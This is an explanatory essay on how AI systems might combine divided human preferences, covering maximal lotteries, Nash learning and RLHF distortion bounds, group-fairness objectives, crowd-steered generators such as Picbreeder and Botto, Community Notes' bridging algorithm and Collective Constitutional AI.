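One method, maximal lotteries, reaches this limit. It uses the majority margin of $y$ over $y'$, which is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$ minus the share who prefer $y'$ to $y$. It compares two lotteries over styles by the average margin between a style drawn from one and a style drawn from the other. A maximal lottery has an average margin of at least zero against every other lottery.

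In the 55–45 population, photographs beat both other styles, so the maximal lottery produces a photograph every time. In the three-way cycle, it produces each style a third of the time. This equal split ties with every alternative, while a lottery that favoured photographs would lose to one that always produced neon.

When the margins in a three-option cycle differ, the maximal lottery gives the options different probabilities. In the 23-ballot example from Conitzer and colleagues, where three voting rules elected three different winners, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by seven. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery selects A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. B is the most likely choice because the only option that beats it, A, loses heavily to C.

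Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, applies the idea to a generator. It replaces the reward model with a preference model that takes two outputs and predicts how many people prefer each. Unlike a reward model, a preference model can represent a cycle. Training then looks for the generator with the best worst-case win rate against any rival:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

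Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an output of $\pi$ to an output of $\pi'$. In practice, developers train the generator against versions of itself and, as in RLHF, penalise it for drifting too far from its starting point. Halpern and colleagues note that with a single prompt, a finite list of outputs and no penalty, the result is exactly the maximal lottery.

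A maximal lottery may not preserve variety. When one output beats all the others, the lottery always selects it. In the harbour example, 45% of users would get watercolours, their least favourite style, every time, compared with 55% of the time under the pooled fit with gentle tuning. Adding exact copies of an output does not change a maximal lottery, but adding near-copies can, however similar they are. If 50.1% of people prefer one of two almost identical photographs, the lottery gives that one all the probability. This may hardly matter to users, since the photographs look alike.

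### How much welfare each method can lose

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning matches the limit exactly, so its distortion is about $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. For RLHF with no limit on how far the generator may drift, they prove an upper bound equal to the square of that expression, and show that the distortion grows at least as fast as $\eta$. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in their setting. The formulas give these values:

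| $\eta$ | Chance of choosing an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The two methods are almost equally good when people answer erratically. They differ much more when people answer decisively, because decisive answers don't show how strongly people feel.

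The proof for Nash learning is short. For any values $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(\eta(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,(Lu - \ell v), \qquad L = \tfrac14, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\frac12}{\eta}.$$

$L$ is the slope of the curve at its steepest point, and $\ell$ is its average slope between equal values and the largest possible gap. Averaging over all users replaces $u$ and $v$ with the average utilities of two generators. The Nash generator wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival, including the generator with the highest average utility, so

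$$0 \le \eta\,(L\,U_{\text{Nash}} - \ell\,U_{\text{best}}).$$

So $U_{\text{best}}/U_{\text{Nash}}$ is at most $L/\ell$, which equals the limit above. The proof for RLHF uses the inequality twice, so its bound is the square of this one.

RLHF looks much worse when the generator must stay close to its starting point. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\eta$. Gölz and colleagues show this with three outputs, a, b and c. Most comparisons involve c, but the original generator almost never produces c and can't move far enough from its starting point to do so, so the choice is between a and b. Nearly everyone gets a small benefit from a and none from b, while a tiny minority loves b. Because raters mostly compare a and b with c, the fitted scores reflect how each does against c. Both nearly always lose, but the minority's votes give b a slightly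 higher score, and tuning then puts almost all the probability on b.

This failure requires a mismatch between the outputs raters compare and those the generator produces. When the two match, the exponential result may not apply, and Gölz and colleagues leave that case open. For developers trying to avoid this failure, the voting rule may matter less than collecting comparisons of outputs the generator is likely to produce.

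A similar warning applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models. It ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these comparisons. It shows new and highly ranked models more often, so models are paired unevenly. Under some uneven patterns, there is no limit on how much worse the top-ranked model can be than another on the list.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

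A worst-case bound does not show how often the worst case occurs. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that universal guarantees can be too pessimistic, because they rule out methods that do well on realistic data. They can also be too optimistic when the data shift or people start to answer strategically.

The harbour example supports the first complaint. If people always answer according to their rankings, the maximal lottery selects photograph, whose worst-case ratio is 1.82, compared with 1.22 for watercolour. The method with the best guarantee over all populations is therefore the riskier one for this population. If answers are inconsistent and $\eta = 5$, the maximal lottery selects the better style in both cases. If the 45% value neon at 0.5, the Borda count selects watercolour in both cases, which loses about 8% of the achievable welfare when the majority values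 watercolour at only 0.1.

How the rules rank by distortion also depends on what we assume about how people answer. The older theory assumes that people always choose whatever they value more. Under that assumption, plurality voting, which counts only first choices, is among the best deterministic rules, and the Borda count's distortion has no finite bound. Gölz and colleagues call some of these recommendations unnatural and offer their own assumption as a better basis for comparing rules. It probably is better, but few developers know the value of $\eta$ for their raters, and the bounds assume it is the same for everyone. The analysis also assumes that tuning can reach any allowed mixture of outputs, and it treats one prompt at a time, although real tuning changes the answers to many prompts at once.

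The bounds are more useful as a guide to what can go wrong. They suggest that the voting rule matters most when a small group has a strong preference and everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. Developers can look for such cases.

### Protecting the group that does worst

A high average can still hide a badly served minority. Chakraborty and colleagues, as Gölz and colleagues summarise them, argue that RLHF may follow the majority and ignore everyone else. Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, aims to protect the worst-off group. If $u_g(y)$ is the average value of output $y$ to group $g$, the objective is

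$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u_g(y)].$$

Suppose the 55% majority values watercolours at 0.1. The minority gets 0 if the system always produces photographs, and the majority gets 0.1 if it always produces watercolours. The best mixture for the worse-off group is about 53% watercolours and 47% photographs, which gives each group 0.53 on average. If the majority instead values watercolours at 0.9, the best mixture is 91% watercolours, and both groups get 0.91.

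This calculation doesn't use the sizes of the groups. A group of 1% with the minority's tastes would get the same mixture, which seems hard to defend for picture styles but easier for something like the Pell Grant example, where the smaller group stands to lose much more. The result also depends on how one divides people into groups, since a small group inside a larger one is unprotected unless somebody has identified it.

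Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a way to set the level of protection. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an output's features. This lets them summarise everything a deployed model does in one list of numbers, its impact. They use the impact to calculate how much each person gains compared with picking outputs at random. The gain is a linear function of the impact, and the achievable impacts form a convex region, so it is straightforward to maximise average welfare while ensuring that no person or group loses more than a stated amount. Protecting the worst-off as far as possible is a special case. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate the trade-offs with people's recorded preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

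A limit of this kind can reduce average welfare only slightly. In the case where the 55% value watercolour at 0.1, suppose the minority must get at least 0.4 on average. The best mixture is then 40% watercolours and 60% photographs, and average welfare falls from 0.55 to 0.532.

These methods need to know how much each group values each output, and a single comparison per person can't show that. Suppose one output is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian should prefer the first output. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that one comparison per person can't identify the output an egalitarian should choose. Answers split 50–50 both when nobody cares and when the population is divided into two equal, opposed camps. Asking each person twice helps, because people who don't care will often contradict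 themselves, while people with a firm view won't. Once two linked answers per person reveal the mix of preferences, developers can pursue any welfare goal. Response times may also provide some information about how strongly people feel.

The objection that egalitarian aims need more data is correct, but they need only modestly more. Average welfare needs less, since Nash learning can guarantee a fraction of it from one comparison per person.

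Group guarantees become stronger if the system can treat people differently. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider a chatbot that knows some things about its users, such as their settings, and can give different lotteries to different groups. If the groups don't overlap, developers can run Nash learning on each one. But people belong to several groups, and $K$ groups can form up to $2^K$ combinations, most of them with very little data.

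Their algorithm keeps one lottery for each group, combines the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's single comparison. With enough data, every group gets the best distortion guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population, measured against that group's best fixed lottery. A group whose members nearly all share a favourite can approach a distortion of 1, which means no loss. The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but small groups still need many.

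Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per respondent and used separate ratings to measure welfare. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. This means the best fixed lottery would have given that group about 8% more welfare than the method did, and about 28% more than ordinary Nash learning did. Another experiment used a language model's ratings of six answers to one question. Both experiments test how well the method selects from a short fixed list. They provide some evidence that the guarantees hold for real preferences, but they don't show what happens when developers tune a generator this way and ask a divided public to judge its new outputs.

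### Who should choose the rule

Critics of explicit rules can reply that picking a rule is itself a contested value judgement. The harbour example bears this out. If people answer according to their rankings, four respectable aims recommend the following:

| Rule or aim | If the 55% value watercolour at 0.9 | If the 55% value watercolour at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | watercolour | watercolour |
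| Maximal lottery | photograph | photograph |
| Highest average welfare | watercolour | photograph |
| Best result for the worse-off group | 91% watercolour, 9% photograph | 53% watercolour, 47% photograph |

No theorem establishes which row is right. Voting rules normally treat all voters alike, but Conitzer and colleagues raise, without answering, the questions of whether experienced or highly rated evaluators should count for more and whether democratic norms carry over to AI development at all. A vote on the voting rule would itself need a voting rule, so at some point a company, a regulator or an assembly has to decide.

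This is a good reason to be modest about any particular rule, but it doesn't justify staying with the default, because the default is the pooled fit, which is also in the table. A developer who prefers the Borda count can still choose it openly and give reasons.

The dispute may also matter less often than the examples suggest, because theorists design their examples to make the rules disagree. If nearly everyone dislikes outputs showing seven-fingered sailors, every sensible rule will reject them. Developers could check how often the choice of rule matters by running several rules on the same comparisons and counting the prompts for which the top-ranked output changes. Only those prompts need a public argument, and there may be few enough of them for people to look at the outputs themselves.

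## The case for letting the crowd steer what is generated

Voting rules and reward models both work from comparisons that have already been collected, and most raters never see how their answers were used. Supporters of crowd steering want people to change the outputs directly, see the effect and then make further changes.

People often can't say what they want until they see it. Someone who has never imagined a harbour in ink and gold leaf can't ask for one, but she may like it at once when it appears. If she dislikes the next batch, she can go back, whereas a reward model keeps applying what it learned from last year's comparisons. Crowd steering also gives people a say in the candidates, because their choices shape the next set. In the harbour example, watercolour wins the Borda count only because neon is among the candidates, and the raters had no say in including it.

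### Breeding pictures and music by common vote

The oldest systems are modeled on plant breeding. Each picture or tune has a genome, a list of numbers or a small program from which the computer builds it. People pick the ones they like, so nobody has to define what makes a picture good. The software then makes randomly altered copies of the chosen genomes, often mixing two parents, and shows the results for another round. Researchers call this interactive evolution.

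In 1999 the software artist Scott Draves started Electric Sheep, a screen saver that shows fractal animations, called sheep, on idle computers and uses those computers to render new ones. Viewers press a key to vote for or against the sheep on the screen, and the popular ones live longer and have more offspring. An artist's statement in the ISEA Archives puts the network at 450,000 computers and people. Viewers could also design sheep by hand and add them to the pool. After studying 11 weeks of the system's operation, Draves concluded in 2005 that it amplified the creativity of its human collaborators more than it optimised anything. Voting may have done more to spread good designs than to produce them.

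A shared vote can also be very slow. The Living Image Project, which ran on the web from September 2006 to November 2007, let each visitor cast up to 25 votes a day and bred a new generation of images after every 300 votes. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report in *Picbreeder* that 14 months and 8,346 votes produced only 25 generations. One person breeding images alone gets through 10 to 20 generations before tiring. Secretan and colleagues add that the project's visitors had no way to coordinate, so the images rarely moved towards anything recognisable.

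DarwinTunes did the same with sound and had far more participants. It began with 100 short loops made by random programs (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012, *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*). Listeners rated the loops on a five-point scale, and the software recombined and mutated the programs behind the best-rated ones. The experiment ran for 2,513 generations, and 6,931 people took part. To measure progress, the researchers later had listeners rate loops from different generations. These ratings rose quickly over the first 500 to 600 generations, partly because the loops had acquired pleasant chords and rhythms, and then levelled off.

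To find out why, they used the Price equation, which splits the change in any trait from one generation to the next into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}.$$

Here $z$ is a loop's value on the trait, such as the clarity of its chords, $w$ is its number of offspring, and $\Delta z$ is the average difference between the offspring and the parent. The first term is selection, which is positive when loops with clearer chords have more offspring. The second is transmission, which is negative when copying and mixing make the offspring's chords less clear than the parents'. The researchers attributed most of the plateau to transmission, because offspring inherited less and less of what had made their parents good. This makes sense, since a random change is more likely to damage a well-made loop than a bad one.

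The plateau is therefore weaker evidence against crowds than it looks, because the software that made the offspring caused much of it. A modern generator does better, since almost any point in its space of outputs gives a presentable picture. Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, tested this on a small scale. Their generator, trained on 81,444 artworks, turned a list of 100 numbers into a picture. In each of 25 generations, five people rated 15 pictures from 1 to 10, and the software bred new lists from those whose pictures had high average ratings. A second version replaced the five people with a model trained on hobby photographers' ratings of photographs.

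Afterwards, 31 other people compared the best results with random pictures from the same generator. They preferred the pictures bred by people 60% of the time and those bred by the model 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. This is some evidence that a generic model of beauty is a poor substitute for live judgement, but the study had only one run with human raters. The model had also learned from strangers' opinions of photographs. A model fitted to the five raters' own scores might have done better, but nobody tested one.

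The five raters often disagreed, sometimes across the whole scale from 1 to 10. Averaging resolves these disagreements the same way each round, so small leads compound. Suppose a pool of harbour pictures starts with equal numbers of photographs and watercolours, and each style gets offspring in proportion to its average rating. If the 55% who prefer photographs value watercolour at 0.9, its average is 0.945 against 0.55 for photograph, and after ten generations there are over 200 watercolours for every photograph. If they value it at 0.1, the averages are 0.505 and 0.55, and photographs make up 70% of the pool after ten generations and 89% after 25. Random changes slow this down, and Hall and Yaman also replaced near-duplicates with new random pictures. Even so, when everyone votes on the same pool, it tends towards one style, much as strong fine-tuning does.

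### Picbreeder, where nobody has to agree

Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007, removed the common vote. A user sees 15 images, selects one or more and presses a button, and the software breeds 15 new images from the selection. She repeats this until she likes an image enough to publish it. Anyone else can then branch from the published image, which means evolving a copy of it and leaving the original unchanged. Two people who want opposite things from the same image can therefore each evolve their own version.

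The genome of a Picbreeder image is a small network that computes the colour of each point. Its inputs are the point's coordinates $x$ and $y$ and its distance $d$ from the centre. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function to the sum,

$$o_k = g_k\Big(\sum_j w_{jk}\,o_j\Big),$$

where $g_k$ is a sine, a cosine, a bell curve, an S-shaped curve or no change at all. Three output nodes give the point's hue, saturation and brightness. The software runs the network once for every pixel, so it can draw the image at any size.

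A network with

$$\text{brightness} = e^{-(3x)^2} + 0.3\sin(10y)$$

draws a bright vertical band crossed by horizontal stripes. The band is symmetrical because the bell curve is, and the stripes repeat because the sine does. If a mutation raises the weight 10 to 20, there are twice as many stripes. If it adds a connection from $x$ to the sine node, giving $\sin(10y + 2x)$, the stripes tilt. A mutation can also insert a new node. Networks start small and grow in this way, so a long line of descent can hold more detail than a short one, and the average published image had about 50 nodes and 147 connections. Random networks of similar size draw patterns with plenty of structure but nothing familiar. The faces, fish and landscapes on the site came from people's selections.

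By August 2010 users had made over 155,000 selections and published more than 7,500 images, 88% of which branched from another image. Branching gets around user fatigue by dividing the work among users. The average published image had taken about 20 generations in its last user's session but 151 in total, spread over nearly ten earlier sessions. In one case, a user took 40 generations to evolve a landscape from a random start. Someone else then turned it into a different landscape in 14, because the shoreline and skyline were already there.

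For the harbour population, this would mean that photographs and watercolours both continue to develop, each guided by people who like them. Picbreeder is a catalogue, so it doesn't produce a default, but a generator still has to return something when a new user types "a harbour at dawn". Picbreeder also had to decide what to show on its front page, and for that it went back to aggregating users' ratings. An image needed at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 to enter the top-rated list, though the page also showed eight random images on each visit to give unpopular ones a chance.

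### Stanley and Lehman's argument against shared objectives

In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Picbreeder co-creator Kenneth Stanley and computer scientist Joel Lehman drew on such cases to argue that the steps leading to a remarkable result usually don't resemble it. Their best-known example is a picture of a car that Stanley bred on Picbreeder from an image of an alien's face, after the eyes had drifted down and begun to look like wheels. Someone trying to breed a car by scoring each image on how much it looked like one would have discarded the alien.

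A common vote is open to the same objection. It keeps what most people already like and drops whatever only one person finds interesting, although that may be the next stepping stone. With branching, one interested person can keep a line going. Stanley and Lehman also apply the argument to research funding and suggest that a proposal that sharply divides reviewers may sometimes deserve money more than one everybody finds fairly good.

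Woolley and Stanley tested part of this in 2011. They took finished Picbreeder images as targets and used an automatic search to breed the same kind of network, scoring each candidate by how closely it matched the target. The search mostly failed to recover the images, even with many more generations than the users had needed. This is good evidence against using resemblance to a target as a guide, but weaker evidence about votes, because people who vote for an image are not comparing it to a target.

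Picbreeder's own statistics are more direct evidence about consensus, and they are mixed. Secretan and colleagues point out that 98% of the 763 top-rated images took more than the 20 generations a lone user can manage. But the top-rated images averaged 154 generations, compared with 151 for all images, and the correlation between generations and ratings was only 0.09. Long chains of branching made images more complex but not noticeably more popular.

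A top-rated image had on average 0.37 children that were also top-rated, compared with 0.09 for images in general, so popularity did help predict which images would have successful children. These averages imply that about 37% of the top-rated images had a top-rated parent, around half had a parent outside that list, and the rest were started from scratch. A site that kept only its most popular images would have lost the starting points of roughly half its later successes. These figures support Stanley and Lehman's view that filtering by popularity loses a lot, though ratings still help show where to look next.

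### Botto, where a model filters before people vote

Botto is a project that generates pictures, has a community vote on them and sells the winner each week. The German artist Mario Klingemann conceived it, and it has run since October 2021. Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein, in *Botto*, describe the loop as it was in 2022:

- A program strings together random words and sentences into prompts.
- Image generators turn the prompts into about 4,000 pictures a week.
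- A taste model, trained on earlier votes, selects 350 of them.
- Members choose between pictures shown two at a time, and the weekly winner goes to auction.
- The votes retrain both the taste model and the prompt generator, and the next week's pictures follow from that.

A model does most of the selecting in this loop. The weekly total of generated pictures had risen to 20,000 by March 2025, according to The Art Newspaper. *This artist has made millions of dollars. And it's not even human* (Chung and Holland, 2026) cites a figure of up to 70,000 a day from the project's website. Voters are still shown only 350 a week. They therefore saw about 9% of the pictures in 2022 and 2% in 2025, and at 70,000 a day they would see less than 0.1%. Anyone who supports crowd steering because it keeps models of taste from deciding should be uneasy about Botto. Its designers partly guard against the problem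 by letting through some pictures unlike those the model predicts will win.

Klingemann thinks the voters have been learning along with the software. He recalls a "post-photographic" style that won no votes at first, until one piece suddenly caught people's attention and rose up the rankings. A filter that passed only the predicted favourites would probably have removed the style before anyone could change their mind about it.

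The voting page also steers attention. Each picture's score is the percentage of its showings in which people picked it. The page shows a high-scoring picture 80% of the time and a low-scoring one 20% of the time. New pictures start with the top score and keep it for their first ten showings, so each gets some exposure. At the end of the week the software removes the 349 pictures with the fewest voting points from the pool of about 1,050.

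Votes do not count equally. Under the rules in Botto's *Voting Points (VP)*, every account that logs in gets 100 free points a week, and members get one more point for each of the project's crypto tokens they stake (lock up in the project). At March 2026 prices, someone could stake 100,000 tokens for under $6,000 and have as many points as 1,000 people who vote for free. If the harbour were put to such a vote, the 45% could get their watercolour by holding, on average, about a quarter more points each than the 55%.

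Simon Hudson, who co-leads the project, defended the system in an interview with the curator Leyla Fakhr. He argued that large holders would lose money if they misused their power, and that one vote per person would require proof that each account belongs to a different person. The system is a reasonable way to run an art business, but it has an obvious defect as a way to combine a population's preferences, because wealth has nothing to do with how much someone likes a particular kind of art.

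In a 2025 experiment, Botto's team dropped the link between tokens and votes. The software wrote short programs that draw pictures, then revised them in response to people's comments and votes. Hudson says the software could continue on its own but rarely did, because people kept giving it input once they could see their effect. Participants went through over 6,500 versions before voting on the final 22. This is perhaps the best evidence in Botto's history that seeing their effect encourages people to take part.

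In the same experiment, one participant campaigned to get a cartoonish safari scene, in which an elephant chases a giraffe, into the 22. When it began to climb towards the top he tried to withdraw his votes, but others had joined in by then and it finished first. It sold for $127,575, the highest price in the set. People who see a running total respond to it as well as to the picture, so a public vote doesn't measure the same thing as a private one.

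Critics doubt the results' value as art. In a discussion that Fakhr moderated in *Is Botto's art any good?*, the artist Bjørn Staal called the process "design-by-committee" and said he didn't find the output particularly interesting. Noah Bolanowski, a collector who had taken part, said that people sometimes pushed the same work in opposite directions, which seemed to confuse the software. Branching would have avoided that by giving each person their own copy of the work.

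The project has recently given the software more decisions. Members used to vote on the theme for each 13-week period, but in 2026 the software set one itself for the first time. Members also approved Botto's *BIP-96*, a trial in which the software chooses a favourite from the 20 leading pictures each week and publishes its reasons. The picture with the most votes still goes to auction. Total sales had passed $6 million by March 2026, which shows that collectors will pay for the pictures, but sales don't measure how well the pictures match what the members, or anyone else, prefer.

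### Community Notes, where divided raters have to agree

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the largest system of this kind for text. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. In July 2025, X began a pilot that lets AI systems write notes too. People still rate the notes, and their ratings determine which ones the public sees. An AI writer can learn from how people rated its earlier notes.

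A plain majority would let the larger political camp publish whatever it liked. X therefore uses a method called bridging, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

$\mu$ is a general average, and $i_u$ is positive for users who rate generously. $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a line. When both have the same sign the predicted rating goes up, and when the signs differ it goes down. Nobody tells the system who is on the left or the right, since it works out the positions from who tends to rate alike. What remains is $i_n$, the helpfulness that shared leanings don't explain. To fit the numbers, the software minimises

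$$\sum_{(u,n)}\Big[(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2 + \lambda_i\,(\mu^2 + i_u^2 + i_n^2) + \lambda_f\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2)\Big]$$

over the ratings $r_{un}$ that people actually gave. X's published guide sets $\lambda_i$ at 0.15 and $\lambda_f$ at 0.03. The heavier penalty makes the fit attribute praise to shared leanings where it can, and credit the note itself only with what is left. In the basic version, a note with at least five ratings appears in public once $i_n$ reaches 0.40. X has since added further models and checks.

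In a simplified case with no penalties or differences in generosity, raters fall into two camps, at $f_u = 1$ and $f_u = -1$. If one camp rates a note $a$ on average and the other rates it $b$, then $\mu + i_n = (a+b)/2$, whatever the sizes of the camps. If the camps make up 90% and 10% of raters, a note that the large camp rates 1 and the small camp rates 0 has a plain average of 0.9 but a bridging score of 0.5. A note that both camps rate 0.7 has a bridging score of 0.7, so it ranks higher.

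In the harbour example, the same calculation gives the photograph 0.5. The watercolour gets 0.95 if the majority values it at 0.9 and 0.55 if the majority values it at 0.1, so bridging selects the watercolour in both cases, even though average welfare slightly favours the photograph in the second. Bridging selects whatever divides people least. That suits a factual correction, which is useless if half its readers dismiss it, but it suits art much less. It is also close to the opposite of what Stanley and Lehman recommend, because a note that one camp finds vital and the other rejects never appears.

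Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Community Notes Reduce Engagement with and Diffusion of False Information Online* that attaching a note to a post reduced its subsequent reposts by about 46%. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the spreading happens before the note arrives. Chuai, Tian and colleagues found in 2024 that introducing Community Notes did not noticeably reduce overall engagement with misleading posts, and they also attributed this to the delay. According to a 2025 analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, over 90% of submitted notes never reach the public.

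AI writers can produce drafts sooner, but they can't supply the agreement that publication requires, and they may even make it scarcer. Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on the system, warn in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that too many machine-written notes could overwhelm the volunteers who rate them.

### Few participants, tired raters and slow progress

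Usually only a few people do the steering. Picbreeder had over 85,000 visits in three years but only about 500 registered users. Ten of them published more than half of the top-rated images, and one person published over 2,500. Secretan and colleagues describe most visitors as mere spectators. They let people start without registering because visitors were leaving before they had evolved anything.

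Botto also has far fewer active participants than members. Chung and Holland report more than 28,000 members, of whom about 5,000 are active. According to a 2024 proposal on Botto's forum, weekly rounds averaged 247 voters over the preceding months, with a peak of 754 some rounds earlier. Decisions about the project itself attract even fewer people, and 34 voters settled a question about the holiday schedule posed by verox.eth (2024).

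A small group could still represent everyone if it were a fair sample, but people who volunteer to breed pictures are probably unlike people who just want a picture. The 45% who love watercolours would be a majority of the participants if they were 1.5 times as likely as everyone else to take part. Neither more rounds of voting nor more volunteers of the same kind would correct this.

People's attention is also limited. Each of Hall and Yaman's five raters had to score 375 pictures to complete 25 generations. Botto's organisers have considered reducing the number of pictures instead of asking for more votes, and a 2026 proposal on Botto's governance page would cut the weekly voting pool to 512. According to the proposal, people would then see less of the output and training might slow down. The problem is worse with text, because a person can judge a picture in a second or two but may need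 several minutes to judge a long answer.

These drawbacks matter when the crowd's choices set what other people get by default, as they would in a generator with millions of users. Supporters can reply that the drawbacks matter little when nobody is bound by the result, since nobody is worse off if 500 enthusiasts breed thousands of pictures and everyone else ignores them. A developer could let volunteers branch freely to find styles that no one had thought to put to a vote, then ask a representative sample of users which should be the default.

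## The case for agreeing on written principles first

People who rate, vote on or breed outputs never have to say why they prefer one. Someone who picks the watercolour harbour may love watercolours or may think that a default should upset nobody, and the record is the same either way. Supporters of written principles want people to argue about the general rule first. Developers then train the system to follow the agreed text, which researchers often call a constitution. A principle also covers prompts for which nobody has compared outputs, so a public that agreed to avoid widely disliked styles wouldn't need separate votes on harbours, weddings and bicycles.

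### Why preferences may be the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and change them as they learn, reflect or take up a new way of life. Preferences also adapt to what people can get. If a generator has produced glossy photographs for years, its users may come to prefer that style, and a survey would then show support for the default that shaped their taste.

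A rating may also measure the wrong thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a case where most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. Their answers fairly measure what they would enjoy, but not whether they think the chatbot should generate those stories, all things considered, including the law.

There is a serious theoretical argument on the other side, based on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose each person's preferences over uncertain outcomes fit the standard axioms of rational choice, so that a utility function $U_i$ represents them. Suppose the system's preferences fit the axioms too, everyone has the same beliefs, and the system prefers one outcome to another whenever all the people do. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

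$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would be should assume they were equally likely to be anyone.

In the harbour example, accepting this can mean ranking a coin toss between the two styles below always producing photographs. Take again the case where the 55% value watercolour at only 0.1. With equal weights, photographs average 0.55, watercolours 0.505 and the coin toss 0.5275. Yet the coin toss gives the majority 0.55 and the minority 0.5, while photographs alone give them 1 and 0. A weighted sum can never score a mixture above both of the options in it, so anyone who prefers the coin toss because each group gets a turn has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that a rational system must satisfy the axioms at all.

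One proposal is to train a system to meet standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected would negotiate. Its proponents say a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a user wants, leaves hard choices to the user and declines to help harm others. It still has to learn each user's tastes, but the standard determines how it uses them. The proponents point out that much RLHF already works this way. Developers often tell raters to judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, so the raters' choices are evidence about a standard and not just about what they like. Pooling preferences may therefore also depend on written principles, because the developer wrote the raters' instructions without asking anybody.

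The philosopher Iason Gabriel reaches a similar position in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than the true moral principles. He and Geoff Keeling later developed this idea into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel, 2025) summarises their argument that telling a system to be helpful, honest and harmless gives too little guidance when several parties have a stake in what it does, and fails to justify its behaviour to the people it affects. Gabriel proposes that the right principles are those that come out of a fair process.

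The 45% who dislike photographs might accept them as the default if they had helped to agree on a general rule and could see how it led to that default. A vote count doesn't give them this reason to accept the result. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses who should choose the rules and proposes a fair process of social deliberation. This depends heavily on what "fair" means, though, and the paper offers only the hope that such processes will improve.

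### How a written text trains a model

In Constitutional AI, the method that Anthropic developed for its Claude models, a language model applies the principles in place of human raters. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's description of the method, which has two phases. In the first, the model criticises and revises its own answers against one of the principles. In the second, it judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and its judgements serve as preference data. The model uses one principle at a time, and each principle comes up many times during training.

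The principles therefore replace the raters, and the reward model combines the principles' rankings much as it would combine people's. Suppose the list has two principles for pictures. The first is to choose the style that most people like best, which ranks photograph first, watercolour second and neon third. The second is to choose the style that fewest people like least, which ranks watercolour first, photograph second and neon third. If training draws each principle equally often, photograph and watercolour each win half of the comparisons between them and tie on the Borda count. If somebody adds the second principle again in different words, watercolour wins two thirds of those comparisons and comes first.

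People who draft a constitution set how much weight each idea gets, even if they don't intend to, because repeating an idea can give it more weight. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, note that the word "harmless" appears six times in the constitution Anthropic was using. When they built a constitution from public input, they merged similar statements by hand to prevent this.

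### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training on principles couldn't fulfil, which left 275 statements, including 21 that they had supplied as examples.

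To select from these, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns and multiplied the groups' levels of agreement:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

A statement with 90% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.45, while one with 70% support in both scores 0.49. Group sizes don't affect the score, as is also true of the bridging score in Community Notes. The effective threshold was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% support in each group. The researchers wanted 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's text contained, and the threshold followed from that alone.

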